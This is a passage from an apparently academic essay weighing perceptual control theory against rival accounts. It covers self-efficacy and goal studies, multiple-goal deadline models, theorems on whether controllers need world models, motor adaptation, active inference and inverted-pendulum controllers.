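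Evidence that people raise their targets is therefore not enough to refute the theory. In *Prevalence and prediction of positive discrepancy creation*, Phillips, Hollenbeck and Ilgen let participants choose how many problems to do on four intellectual tasks over several trials, and found that people quite often set goals above their past performance. This finding counts only against a loop whose target never changes, though they present it as a test between the two theories.

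This reply is too easy if a defender of PCT can always add a higher loop after the fact. It becomes testable once someone specifies what the higher loop perceives and its reference value. In the example of the runner, the increases shrink from 10 kilometres to 7.5 and then 5.6, and a runner who passed 100 kilometres should set the next target lower. Bandura, by contrast, expects people who surpass a standard to raise their aspirations. Measuring how the size of the increases changes would be more informative than counting how often people increase their targets.

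Bandura accepted that an executive system above a feedback loop could raise or lower the loop's standards. But he insisted that this system would have to predict how much effort a task needs, judge its own capabilities, react emotionally to its performance and reflect on whether its standards were suitable. The disagreement is therefore largely about what the top of the hierarchy has to contain, which is the part Powers described most vaguely.

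Bandura also objects to the idea that small goals merely serve big ones. He argues that people get satisfaction from reaching a subgoal, and that a nearby challenge often motivates them more than the distant goal it serves. The basic hierarchy doesn't predict this. Carver and Scheier could perhaps explain it, because progress towards an essay due on Friday is much easier to notice than progress towards a degree.

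### Does confidence improve performance?

The two theories also differ on self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do something. Bandura holds that people with more self-efficacy set higher goals, try harder and persist longer. Powers argued in 1991 that high self-efficacy could also make people perform worse.

His argument resembles the case of the faulty speedometer. Suppose a player in a puzzle game aims to consider ten clues before each move, but confidence makes the player overestimate the number considered by 25 per cent. After eight clues, the player believes they have considered ten, so the error is zero and they stop thinking too soon. More confident players stop even earlier.

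Vancouver, Thompson and Williams (2001), in *The changing signs in the relationships among self-efficacy, personal goals, and performance*, tested this with the game Mastermind, in which a player tries to work out a hidden pattern of colours and the computer gives clues after each guess. In the first study, 56 students played repeatedly, so the researchers could compare each student's good and bad games as well as compare students with one another.

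The two comparisons gave opposite results. Students who were more confident on average also played better on average. *Response to Bandura*, a later web page by Vancouver, puts this correlation at 0.54. But when a student was more confident than usual, the next game tended to go worse. The researchers' explanation is that playing well makes students confident, but the confidence itself does some harm.

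Such within-person results may be partly a statistical artifact. If an analysis measures each score from the player's own average, a high score in one game means that the other scores, taken together, must fall slightly below that average. Over ten games, the expected correlation between any two scores is −1/9, or about −0.11, even if the scores are pure noise. Confidence that rises after a good game will therefore show some of this negative relation to the next score.

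An experiment that changes people's confidence avoids the problem. In *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance*, Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues (2002) raised the self-efficacy of 43 out of 87 students, who then did worse on the next game. In a second study, 104 students also reported how confident they were that they had taken the earlier clues into account. Self-efficacy made them overconfident about this, and so more likely to make logic errors, which are guesses that the clues had already ruled out, such as a guess with red in it after the clues showed that the pattern had none. These results are the most direct support for Powers's explanation, because they concern the perception that confidence is supposed to distort.

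Confidence did not always hurt performance, even in Vancouver's research. In a second study from 2001, with 185 students, the researchers assigned the goals. Students with harder goals performed better, and among those with a difficult goal, higher self-efficacy predicted better performance. Vancouver notes that confident students were also more willing to accept difficult goals.

Bandura and Locke (2003), in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited*, answered that nine meta-analyses and a large body of research on goal setting contradict the idea that belief in one's capabilities is debilitating. They also argued that Mastermind depends largely on luck. Vancouver replied that some students consistently played better than others, and that he had discarded games solved on the first guess because only luck could explain those.

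Vancouver is more convincing about luck. The meta-analyses are harder to judge. Where they compare different people, they can't separate the effect of confidence from that of ability, because able people have good reason to be confident. But Bandura and Locke say their evidence comes from diverse methods, and experiments that manipulated self-efficacy would not have this weakness.

*Revisiting the Within-Person Self-Efficacy and Performance Relation* (2006) examined classroom exams and a computerized learning task. In both, good performance raised later self-efficacy, but self-efficacy did not improve later performance. In *An examination of the dynamic relationship between self-efficacy and performance*, Yeo and Neal (2006) had people practice an air traffic control task repeatedly, and found that the same person tended to perform worse when more confident in that specific task.

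Vancouver and Kendall (2006), in *When self-efficacy negatively relates to motivation and performance in a learning context*, studied a case closer to that of a student working for a degree. They asked students, usually two days before an exam, what grade they would get if they took it immediately and how long they planned to study. Students planned less study when they felt better prepared. The evidence for an effect on grades was much weaker. Bandura had the data reanalysed with newer software, which moved the p-value from 0.046 to 0.051, just above the conventional threshold for significance, though the estimated effect stayed the same size. Studying less does little harm to students who are as well prepared as they feel, and Vancouver says he never expected to detect an effect on grades, since students would have to misjudge their preparation badly and rely on that judgement.

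*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Within-Person Self-Efficacy Domain* (Sitzmann and Yeo, 2013) is the most useful summary of the within-person evidence. The average correlation between self-efficacy and performance was 0.23. But people generally improve and gain confidence with practice, so the two rise together even if neither affects the other. With this steady trend removed, the correlation fell to 0.06 and was no longer significant. The correlation between past performance and later self-efficacy was at least 0.4. On average, then, the studies support neither a strong benefit nor a strong harm from confidence, though an average near zero could also result from real effects in opposite directions that cancel out.

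Vancouver and Purl (2017), in *Computational Model of Self-Efficacy's Various Effects on Performance*, built a model in which the same set of processes can make confidence raise performance, lower it or have no effect. Confidence helps when people decide whether to take on a goal, but can hurt while they pursue it. Suppose a student has 20 pages to learn and 12 hours to learn them. A student who expects to learn half a page an hour would need 40 hours, and gives up. A more confident student, who expects to learn two pages an hour, sets aside ten hours. Beyond that point more confidence reduces effort, and a student who expects to learn four pages an hour sets aside only five hours.

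In the model, confidence can also affect performance by distorting perception, as Powers suggested. This should matter more when feedback is ambiguous, because clear feedback leaves less room for distortion. The model reproduces the results of an earlier experiment that varied how ambiguous the feedback was. This is encouraging, but the experiment was published before Vancouver and Purl built the model. Because the model can produce a positive, negative or null effect of confidence, it needs to predict in advance which one will occur.

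### Several goals and a deadline

A simple loop doesn't decide whether a goal is worth attempting, let alone choose between goals. Schmidt and DeShon studied this kind of choice in 2007 by asking people to make class schedules for students at two fictitious colleges. Participants could work on only one schedule at a time, and new students kept joining the queues. Early on, participants mostly worked for the college with the longer queue. As the deadline approached, they switched to the one with the shorter queue.

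Loops that competed in proportion to their errors would explain the first half of this pattern but not the second, because the longer queue always has the bigger error. In *A Formal, Computational Theory of Multiple-Goal Pursuit*, Vancouver, Weinhardt and Schmidt (2010) reproduced both halves by combining PCT with expectancy theory, in which people weight an outcome's importance by how likely they think it is.

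Ballard, Vancouver and Neal, in *On the pursuit of multiple goals with different deadlines*, set out the model step by step. A comparator subtracts current performance from each goal to give the distance d, which is the error. Multiplying d by the goal's importance gives its valence V, the value of working on it now. Multiplying d by the time the person expects each unit of progress to take gives the time required, TR. The model compares this with the time available, TA, to get the expectancy E, the person's sense of how likely success is. In a later version,

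E = 1/(1 + exp(−γ(TA − TR)))

where γ sets how sensitive the person is to spare time. If there is exactly enough time, E is 0.5. The expected utility of working on a goal is V × E, and the model works on whichever goal has the higher value.

Suppose a student needs 20 more units of work in history and 10 in physics, each unit takes a day, both subjects are equally important and γ is 0.2. New assignments keep replacing finished ones, so the distances are unchanged 20 days later.

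| Days left | Subject | Distance | Expectancy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | History | 20 | 0.88 | 17.6 |
| 30 | Physics | 10 | 0.98 | 9.8 |
| 10 | History | 20 | 0.12 | 2.4 |
| 10 | Physics | 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 |

With 30 days left, the student works on history because they are further behind in it. With 10 days left, they have almost no chance of catching up in history, so they switch to physics.

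Vancouver and his co-authors build their model from comparators like those in Powers's loops, and even the final choice is a subtraction of one utility from another. Unlike the driver's loop, however, the model predicts how long each goal will take, which requires a small world model. It also evaluates two options and picks the better one, which is a very short search. So the best-developed control model of long-term goals explains how people switch between goals by adding a search to the loops.

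One later version of the model includes a way of learning how fast work progresses. Another, which Ohio Forum describes, incorporates decision field theory. In that theory, a preference builds up as a person considers the possible outcomes of each action, and the person chooses once the preference is strong enough.

The original model also wrongly predicted that people would work on the later-due of two otherwise similar goals, because a later deadline raises expectancy. Ballard and colleagues tested this prediction with a farming game. Each week, players chose one of two crops to water. The watered crop grew by an average of 6 centimetres, and the other by an average of zero. Each crop had to reach 180 centimetres by the end of its growing season. The first experiment yielded 40,925 usable decisions from 48 students.

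Across four experiments, players generally favoured the crop with the earlier deadline. In the first experiment, this preference weakly reversed when a crop started 150 centimetres short of its target. Such a crop needed about 25 weeks of watering, so it was unlikely to reach its target in a season of 10 or 20 weeks, and players may have given up on it.

The model that fitted best replaced distance with time pressure, the ratio TR/TA, and discounted goals whose deadlines were further away:

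U = VE/(1 + Γ × TA)

Here U is the expected utility and Γ sets how steeply the person discounts. This fits people's choices better, but it raises the same worry as the changes that saved the standard tracking model. The researchers suggest that people attend to distance when goals share a deadline and to time pressure when they don't, but the model does not explain how people switch between the two. The four models they compared also belong to the same family, so the comparison shows which additions help but not whether the feedback loops are needed.

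### Keeping track of progress

A feedback loop cannot control something it does not sense, so if people pursue goals through such loops, prompting them to check their progress should help them reach those goals. *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb, Chang and colleagues, 2016) combined 138 studies with 19,951 participants. Each study randomly assigned people to either an intervention that encouraged them to monitor their progress or a control condition. Monitoring helped people attain their goals. Because assignment was random, this is much better evidence of cause and effect than the finding that successful people monitor their progress.

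This does not favor PCT over its rivals, however. Bandura made self-monitoring a main part of his theory, and a planner also needs to know how far a plan has progressed. Harkin and colleagues attribute the prediction to control theory "and other frameworks".

The theories differ more about people who are ahead of their target. Suppose a student is aiming for 60 per cent in a course and does not realise that their average so far is 70. If the loop's target is fixed, telling the student their average should reduce the time they spend on the course. Bandura would expect a confident student to aim higher and keep working. If a higher loop sets the target, PCT could allow either result, so an experimenter would first have to find out why the student wants 60 per cent. A student who needs it only to pass the year should ease off, while one who is trying to become a good physicist may not.

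## Whether a controller needs a model of what it controls

The student who switches from history to physics has to estimate how long the work will take. A driver's lane-keeping loop works without such an estimate, and some supporters of PCT count this as an advantage over theories in which the brain predicts the results of its commands. Many engineers and neuroscientists think instead that nothing can control a system well without containing a model of it. Several theorems seem to support them, but "model" does not mean the same thing in all of these theorems.

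### The thermostat argument

Richard Kennaway, the mathematician who commented on Powers's simulated arm, set out the case against models in 2009. It has three premises:

1. A model is a structure whose parts relate to one another as the corresponding parts of the thing modelled do. In a weather simulation, for example, the numbers for pressure and wind affect each other as real pressure and wind do.
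2. A thermostat contains only a rule from input to output. It turns the heating on below one temperature and off above another, and nothing in it stands for the heater, the walls or the weather.
3. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room.

Control does not require a model, though Kennaway accepts that some controllers contain one. When measurements arrive late, for example, engineers sometimes use a Smith predictor, which simulates the machinery as it runs and acts on the simulation's estimate of its current state instead of waiting for the measurement. Kennaway also accepts that only experiments can show whether brains contain models.

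Critics accepted that thermostats work but disputed the other two premises. Some proposed that a controller has a model of its environment whenever the two share mutual information, meaning that knowing the state of one reduces uncertainty about the other. A thermostat then has a model, because its sensor reading narrows down the temperature of the room. By the same definition, a stone lying in the sun has a model of the weather. Kennaway answered that hardly anyone uses the word "model" so loosely elsewhere. He also pointed out that a thermometer carries the same information as the thermostat's sensor and controls nothing, so the information does not explain the control. This shows that information is not enough for control, though it is still necessary, since a thermostat with a dead sensor cannot regulate the temperature.

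Other critics pointed out that a thermostat's designer had to know that heaters warm rooms in order to wire the switch the right way round. Kennaway agrees that the designer has a model, but says the thermostat doesn't contain it. Once installed, the thermostat works because of its wiring, whatever the reasons for that wiring. He treats evolution the same way, as explaining why an animal has a certain reflex but not how the reflex works.

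The wiring does carry some information about the house. If someone connects the same thermostat to an air conditioner, it will keep cooling a cold room. But the wiring reflects only one fact, whether the switch warms or cools the room, and the thermostat can use that fact only to control the temperature. A model in Kennaway's sense could also help answer questions its builder never considered, such as how long the room would take to warm up with a window open.

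It may be impossible to tell from a controller's behaviour alone whether it contains an explicit model. Andrew (1967), in *To model or not to model*, compared self-improving controllers with and without one and showed that the two kinds may be mathematically equivalent.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

The most famous argument on the other side has a slogan for a title. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to have changed model-making from optional to compulsory. They concluded that a brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment. (This is the same Ashby from whom Powers took the idea of reorganization.)

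Their theorem concerns a system that can be in various states, each with a fixed probability. The regulator takes an action, and state and action together determine an outcome. A regulator is optimal if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of how spread out they are, which is zero if the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator acts according to a mapping

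h: S → R

where S is the set of states and R the set of actions. In other words, it always takes the same action in the same state.

For the proof, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from one action to the other can make the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal, which lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. In an optimal regulator, then, all the actions that might occur in a given state lead to the same outcome. For each state, one can keep any one of these actions and drop the rest without changing the entropy, which leaves a mapping from states to actions.

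The slogan that every good regulator must be a model of its system goes too far, because the proof drops actions that work equally well. Suppose a room has two identical heaters, and on cold days either of them will bring it to 20 degrees. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between them is optimal, but its action is not a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby call such regulators "unnecessarily complex" and grant that they need not be models. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that Conant and Ashby's theorem does not show what its title claims, even in its own terms.

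The meaning of "model" is a bigger problem. The theorem requires only that the action depend on the state in a fixed way. An accumulating loop with a reference value of 20 settles at an output of 30 when the disturbance is −10, and at 35 when it is −15. This mapping from disturbances to actions, which is also Powers's behavioural illusion, qualifies the loop as a model of the disturbance even though the loop never senses the disturbance.

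The mapping can even be constant. If closing the shutters keeps a room at the same temperature in all weathers, an optimal regulator can keep them closed. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that a policy that assigns the same action to every state would count as a model. Low entropy also means only that the outcome is constant, not that anyone wants it. A regulator that kept the room at 5 degrees would do as well by this measure as one that kept it at 20.

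Conant and Ashby called feedback from error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because some error has to occur before the regulator can respond. In their example, a cow is in a stream of ice-cold air, and a sensitive thermometer in its brain shows the temperature rising without first falling, because the skin has already signalled the cold. PCT can explain this, since reorganization can connect a signal from the skin to the temperature loop. But the cow is then responding to a cause of error before the error arises, which the basic loop cannot do. Responding early helps less when the basic loop has high gain, because such a loop leaves little error to prevent.

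### Pushes, ramps and waves

Control engineers have a more precise result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976. If a controller must completely cancel every disturbance of a certain class once it has had time to settle, and keep doing so even if the properties of the machinery drift a little, then its feedback loop must contain a component that can produce the same patterns of disturbance with no input.

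An accumulator is the simplest example. A constant disturbance obeys the equation

dd/dt = 0

and an accumulated output obeys

do/dt = ke

where k is the rate of accumulation and e the error. When the error is zero, the second equation has the same form as the first. The accumulator can hold any constant value without input, which is why accumulation removes the error that a proportional output leaves.

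Other disturbances need other generators:

| Disturbance | Equation it obeys | Generator the loop needs |
|---|---|---|
| Constant push | dd/dt = 0 | One accumulator |
| Steadily growing push | d²d/dt² = 0 | Two accumulators in a row |
| Wave of angular frequency ω | d²d/dt² = −ω²d | An oscillator of the same frequency |

The internal model principle applies only to perfect control. Without delay, a loop with a single accumulator reduces a wave to a fraction ω/√(k² + ω²) of its size, where k is the loop's gain and ω is the wave's angular frequency. At ω = 1 per second, 20 per cent of the wave remains when k = 5 and 2 per cent when k = 50. Delay limits how high k can go, but a loop can still counteract a wave quite well without an oscillator inside it.

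The tracking model of Parker, Weightman and colleagues shows why the condition about drift also matters. If the model had no delay and shifted the perceived target forward by exactly the target's velocity divided by the gain, the cursor would settle onto any smoothly moving target and follow it perfectly, even without an oscillator in the loop. If the gain then fell by 10 per cent, some error would return, whereas a loop with the right oscillator would still track the wave perfectly as long as it remained stable.

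Kennaway would probably call the accumulator a trivial model, in which one number stands for another. He allows that controllers contain trivial models but denies that such models explain how controllers work. But the accumulator's ability to hold a value explains why the error disappears. The oscillator is even harder to dismiss, since it must match the disturbance's frequency. So Kennaway is right that control does not require a model, but perfect and robust control of a patterned disturbance requires at least a small one.

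There are also versions of the principle for systems that are not linear. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, reconstruct one of these and find that it rests on four assumptions:

1. The disturbances come from a source that the controller cannot influence.
2. Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches its target states and stays there.
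3. Once it is there, the controller runs on without responding to its input.
4. Each state of the source then goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

Given all four assumptions, the controller's states follow those of the source of the disturbances, in the sense that a map from one to the other preserves how they change. Baltieri and colleagues consider the third assumption strong and the fourth hard to justify. A controller that keeps a noisy system within a margin of its target, like a driver in gusty wind, breaks the third because it has to keep responding to the noise. Without the fourth, a theorem still holds, but the controller then models the whole system, including itself, and not just the source of the disturbances. The "model" is also a relation that an engineer can draw between two systems, and it need not correspond to a separate mechanism in the controller.

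### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that does cover every good regulator, by changing what it means to have a model. They describe an agent as a machine whose internal state determines its action and changes with each sensor reading. A joint state combines a state of the agent with a state of its environment. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of joint states, all of which count as good, that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

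An observer can then attribute beliefs to the agent. For each of the agent's internal states, the observer lists the environmental states that can accompany it within the set, and treats this list as what the agent believes possible. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently. After an action and a sensor reading, the new list includes every possibility that someone who held the old belief and knew how the environment works could not rule out.

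A thermostat might turn the heating on at 20 degrees and off at 21, in a room whose temperature never goes more than 0.1 degrees past either point. While the heating is on, the temperature is between 19.9 and 21 degrees, so the observer attributes that belief to the thermostat. When the heating goes off, the belief becomes "between 20 and 21.1". These beliefs are always true and change when they should, but only the observer knows how rooms warm and cool.

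Virgo and colleagues accept that a model can be trivial. They apply their theorem to a doorstop, which has only one state and so only one belief, which never changes, unlike a detective's beliefs, which change with every clue. Because trivial models count, they reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers should always begin by building a model. Their theorem therefore does not affect Kennaway's claim about the inside of a thermostat. It also makes having a model a matter of degree, which depends on how closely the agent's changing states follow those of its environment.

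### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues ask what an agent must have learned if, unlike a thermostat, it can achieve a wide range of goals, including goals that take many steps. They argue that a sufficiently general agent cannot rely on loops of perception and action alone. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed in 1991 that such loops could be enough for intelligent behaviour, because the world is its own best model.

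The term "world model" is still ambiguous in machine learning. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers have used it for learned simulators, video generators and several other things. Richens and colleagues define it precisely, as an estimate, with bounded error, of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

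The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe them fully and get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent's policy takes in a goal as well as the history so far, and always gives the same action for the same input. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

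In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3. The experimenter sets the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can step left, press the button 100 times and see the door open at most r times, or it can step right, press the button 100 times and see the door open more than r times. The agent's first step shows which result it is betting on. If r is 29, it does best to step right, because the door has about a 54 per cent chance of opening more than 29 times. If r is 30, it does best to step left. An optimal agent therefore switches sides when r reaches 30, and the experimenter can infer that the door opens about 30 per cent of the time. By repeating this for every state, action and next state, the experimenter can reconstruct the whole environment from the agent's policy, without looking inside the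 agent.

If the true probability is P, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each press in the example adds two sub-goals, one for pressing the button and one for the result, and the first step adds one more, so the depth is 201. If δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.05 of the true value. Even if the agent succeeds at only a tenth of the highest possible rate (δ = 0.9), the estimate is within 0.15.

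Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that did not meet the competence condition. They trained each agent on records of random behaviour in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals at every depth. The recovered model still had a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the depth n of the goals the agents could pursue increased.

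Richens and colleagues prove that short-sighted agents are an exception. If all of an agent's goals concern what happens immediately after its first action, even an optimal policy need not reveal anything about the probabilities. For example, an agent choosing between two buttons to open a door only has to know which is more likely to work. If that is always the red button, the agent will press it whether it works 30 per cent of the time or 90, so its choice does not reveal the probability.

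*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot observe everything. For random policies, the proof requires δ to be below one half. This limit is needed because, in the door example, an agent that chose its first step by tossing a coin would win half of the bets, whatever the probabilities were. No agent can win more than all of them, so the coin-tosser always does at least half as well as the best possible agent, even though its choices contain no information about the door.

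None of this contradicts Kennaway. A thermostat accepts only one kind of goal, a temperature, so it cannot be given a bet on a door. People can take such bets, so if PCT is to be a general theory of people, the information has to be somewhere in the hierarchy, though the theorem does not specify its form. Richens and colleagues stress that they have shown only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

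The policy could be an enormous table with a separate entry for every goal and history. An experimenter could work out the probabilities by comparing entries, but no part of the table would behave like the door, so it would not be a model by Kennaway's definition. Such a table is impractical, though, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes notes. An agent that handles deep goals with limited memory probably needs something more compact, and a structure that mirrors the environment is an obvious candidate. This argument is plausible, but the theorems do not prove it.

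### What practice teaches an arm

The best-known experimental evidence for models in human movement comes from a 1994 study by Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi. People held the handle of a robot arm and reached for targets while the robot pushed on their hand with a force that depended on the hand's velocity. The force badly distorted their movements at first, but with practice their paths became almost normal again. When the researchers removed the force without warning, the paths bent in the opposite direction, roughly mirroring the first distorted movements. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi called these errors after-effects and concluded that the nervous system had gradually built a model of the forces and was using it to predict and cancel them.

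After-effects rule out one simple explanation, that people learn only to stiffen their arm. In PCT, stiffening would mean raising the gain of the loops that control the arm's position. Let p be the hand's sideways distance from a straight path, with a reference value of zero, and let c be a learned push that the arm adds regardless of error. The resting equation becomes

p = (c + d)/(1 + G)

A moving arm is not at rest, but the equation is enough to show the difference. If the robot's push d is 30, the hand's sideways error is:

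| | Robot pushing | Robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice (G = 9, c = 0) | 3 | 0 |
| After stiffening (G = 29, c = 0) | 1 | 0 |
| After learning to push back (G = 9, c = −30) | 0 | −3 |

Only the learned push produces an error in the opposite direction.

A defender of PCT could point out that accumulators produce after-effects too. A loop that has accumulated enough output to cancel a steady push will keep producing it for a moment after the push stops, and the arm will swing the other way. But the robot's force changed with the direction of movement and disappeared whenever the hand was still, so the output left over from one reach would often be wrong for the next.

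A better reply is that, during practice, reorganization could connect the perceived velocity of the hand to the reference values of the loops that control the arm's position. Each movement would then automatically shift those values against the expected push, so the loops would produce after-effects without simulating anything.

But the new connection has to match the robot. If the robot pushes with a force of 30 at a velocity of 10, the connection has to supply 3 units of opposing push per unit of velocity, in the right direction for each movement. The relation between velocity and push in the nervous system then matches the one between velocity and force in the world, which comes close to Kennaway's definition of a model. PCT can explain the after-effects, but probably only by accepting a model of this limited kind.

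Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi also found after-effects in places where people had never felt the force. This counts against the idea that people memorized a separate correction for each movement, and fits the idea that they learned a general rule relating velocity to force. The evidence fits better if that rule uses the velocities of the joints, because the learning carried over in a way that followed the joints and muscles more closely than the position of the handle.

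Neuroscientists also argue for models because sensory feedback arrives late. The brain could compensate for the delay as a Smith predictor does, with a forward model that uses a copy of the outgoing commands to estimate where the arm is now. If the forward model were exact, delay would no longer limit the gain, but the brain would still detect unexpected disturbances late.

PCT can do without a forward model by leaving the fastest corrections to spinal reflexes, which have shorter delays, or by extrapolating from perceived velocity, as in Parker and colleagues' tracking model. If a hand moves at 20 centimetres per second and the delay is 133 milliseconds, the hand is about 2.7 centimetres beyond the position the brain senses. Adding the velocity times the delay to the sensed position corrects this error as long as the velocity is steady. When the hand is about to stop, extrapolation puts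 it too far ahead, whereas a forward model that received the command to stop could allow for the stop. Sudden stops and reversals are therefore a better test of the two accounts than smooth tracking.

### Moving by expecting to have moved

Active inference, a theory developed largely by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, resembles PCT but gives the system a probabilistic model from the start. *Priors and proprioceptive predictions* (Parr, Ramstead and Friston, 2025) applies the theory to movement. It proposes that the brain sends the spinal cord predictions of what the sensors in the muscles will signal, rather than commands to contract. Reflexes then move the limb until the sensors match the prediction. The prediction serves as Powers's reference value, and the gain of the reflex depends on the brain's confidence in that prediction. A "prediction" here can be what the model implies about sensations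 at this moment, not only about future ones.

Parr and colleagues consider the two theories largely compatible and show that the equations of the basic PCT loop follow from theirs if the limb settles very quickly after each change in output. They acknowledge that Mansell and others reject this view.

They also compare their theory with optimal control theory, which uses a forward model and an inverse model. The inverse model works out which commands will produce a desired result. In active inference, reflexes replace the inverse model, because a feedback loop can reach the right muscle force without calculating it. Powers made the same argument about the driver.

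PCT and active inference differ about perception. In PCT, the perceptual signal is a transformation of the sensory input. In active inference, it is a belief that combines the input with prior expectations, each weighted by its precision, or reliability. Suppose someone expects their hand to be at position 20, but their senses place it at 10. If the senses get three times the weight of the expectation, the belief is (20 + 3 × 10)/4, or 12.5. In a PCT loop with a reference value of 20, the perceptual signal would be 10.

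In active inference, the brain has to expect a hand to be up already in order to raise it. If it gives its senses too much weight, it will revise the expectation instead of moving the hand. In the example, the reflex would work towards 12.5, not 20. Proponents of active inference answer that the brain gives its senses less weight during movement. PCT needs no such adjustment because the reference value is separate from the perceptual signal, so evidence about the hand's position does not change the reference value.

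Parr and colleagues support their account with evidence from neurological disorders. Damage to the pathways from the brain to the spinal cord often makes reflexes brisker, so they infer that these pathways normally reduce the gain of the reflexes. Some people who have lost the sense of where their limbs are can hold their arms out with their eyes open, but their arms wander when they close their eyes. Parr and colleagues suggest that vision had been compensating for the missing signals, and that without it, nothing checks the fluctuations in the brain's predictions. PCT can explain both findings almost as easily, because it also has reflexes with adjustable gain, and in PCT a loop loses control without its perceptual signal.

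A better test would be to change how reliable the senses are. An experimenter could blur a person's view of their hand and ask them where the hand is. According to active inference, their answer should shift towards where they expected the hand to be. The basic PCT loop has no term for reliability, so it does not predict this shift.

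## What control hierarchies can do without search, and where they fail

Powers thought that layered feedback loops could produce behaviour that looks planned. An extract from his 2008 book in IAPCT's *Living Control Systems III Demonstration Instructions* (2024) declares that people "do not plan actions and then carry them out". Whether loops alone are enough depends on what counts as planning, because the word covers several abilities:

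1. Reaching the same end by different means, as a driver does by steering differently in every wind.
2. Recovering from a disturbance, such as a skid.
3. Doing things in the right order, such as finding the key before going to the door.
4. Taking a detour, which means moving away from a goal in order to reach it.
5. Avoiding irreversible mistakes, such as shutting the door with the only key inside.
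6. Solving a problem that needs a new combination of familiar steps.

The first two need only the basic loop. The other four are harder because the right action may depend on something that no loop senses yet.

### Balancing a pole

Powers's *Inverted Pendulum* (1998) described a simulated cart with a weight balanced above it on a hinged rod. The user picks a position for the weight, and the cart has to take it there without letting it fall. To move the weight to the right, the cart must first go left so the rod leans right. The cart then catches up with the weight, and near the end it gets ahead, so the rod leans back and the weight slows down.

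Five loops do this. An error in the weight's position sets a target for its velocity, and an error in its velocity sets a target for its acceleration. An error in its acceleration sets a target for the cart's position, and an error in the cart's position sets a target for the cart's velocity. The last loop turns the error in the cart's velocity into a force on the cart. Kennaway later removed the acceleration loop because the weight's acceleration is nearly proportional to how far the weight is ahead of the cart. The remaining four loops worked about as well.

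Powers says that the behaviour "looks complex and programmed, but it is in fact neither". The cart makes a small detour by first moving away from the target, and no loop compares this route with any other. But the detour works because Powers knew how gravity acts on a leaning rod and arranged the levels accordingly.

The arrangement fails when the rod leans more than about 30 degrees. Moving the cart left then drags the weight left instead of tipping it right, so the corrections increase the error. Powers says a person would switch to another method, such as swinging the weight in large loops until it came back within range. In his theory, a higher system would make that switch, but he did not build one.

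### Four loops against a standard controller

*Implementation of a Perceptual Controller for an Inverted Pendulum Robot* (Johnson, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) compared the four-loop version with a linear quadratic regulator (LQR). To use this standard method, an engineer supplies a linear model of the machine and weights that set how heavily to penalise each kind of error and the use of force. The method then calculates the feedback gains that minimise the total penalty.

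In simulation, the PCT controller took longer than the LQR controller to reach a new position, but the rod's angle overshot less and settled sooner. After a 5-newton push lasting 1.5 seconds, the LQR system needed nearly 6 seconds to recover, while the PCT cart hardly moved.

The LQR weights explain much of this difference. They penalised the rod's angular velocity a hundred times as heavily as the cart's position, which discourages the quick tilts that a fast recovery needs. They also imply a response of only 10 newtons per metre of error in the cart's position, so a steady push of 5 newtons would leave the cart half a metre off target. Unlike the LQR controller, the PCT controller had a leaky accumulator, which helps against steady pushes. Engineers often add an accumulator to LQR controllers for that reason. Johnson and colleagues point out that another team's LQR controller also took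 about 6 seconds to settle at a new position, but that does not make the push test fair.

The layers themselves make less difference than one might expect. Let x and v be the weight's position and velocity, s its lead over the cart, w the cart's velocity and r the target position. If each of the four loops simply multiplies its error by a gain, the force on the cart is

F = K₄(K₃(s − K₂(K₁(r − x) − v)) − w)

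This multiplies out to a weighted sum of r − x, v, s and w. LQR also produces a weighted sum of four measurements, and while the rod is nearly upright, the two sets of measurements carry the same information. So apart from the accumulator and a limit on its output, the two methods are different ways of choosing the same four weights. A practical advantage of Powers's method is that someone can adjust the loops one at a time without a model of the machine.

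The fairest test compared PCT with LQR and a simpler proportional controller on the same real two-wheeled Lego robot, which had to stay upright in one place while cameras tracked it. Under PCT, the robot stayed within 5 millimetres of its position, with an angle error of about 2 degrees. Under the other two controllers, it swung by about 5 degrees. However, the researchers tuned all three controllers by hand, and they cite another team's LQR robot, with different wheels, that swung by only about 3 degrees.

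Johnson and colleagues reported tests with pushes and changes of target on the real robot only for PCT, partly because they could not deliver exactly the same push twice. The robot recovered from pushes that moved it more than 15 centimetres, though one recovery took over 25 seconds. They accept that hand-tuning rules out a definitive ranking of the controllers. Their results show that a PCT controller can do this job well, but not that it is better than a well-tuned standard one.

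### Robots that walk

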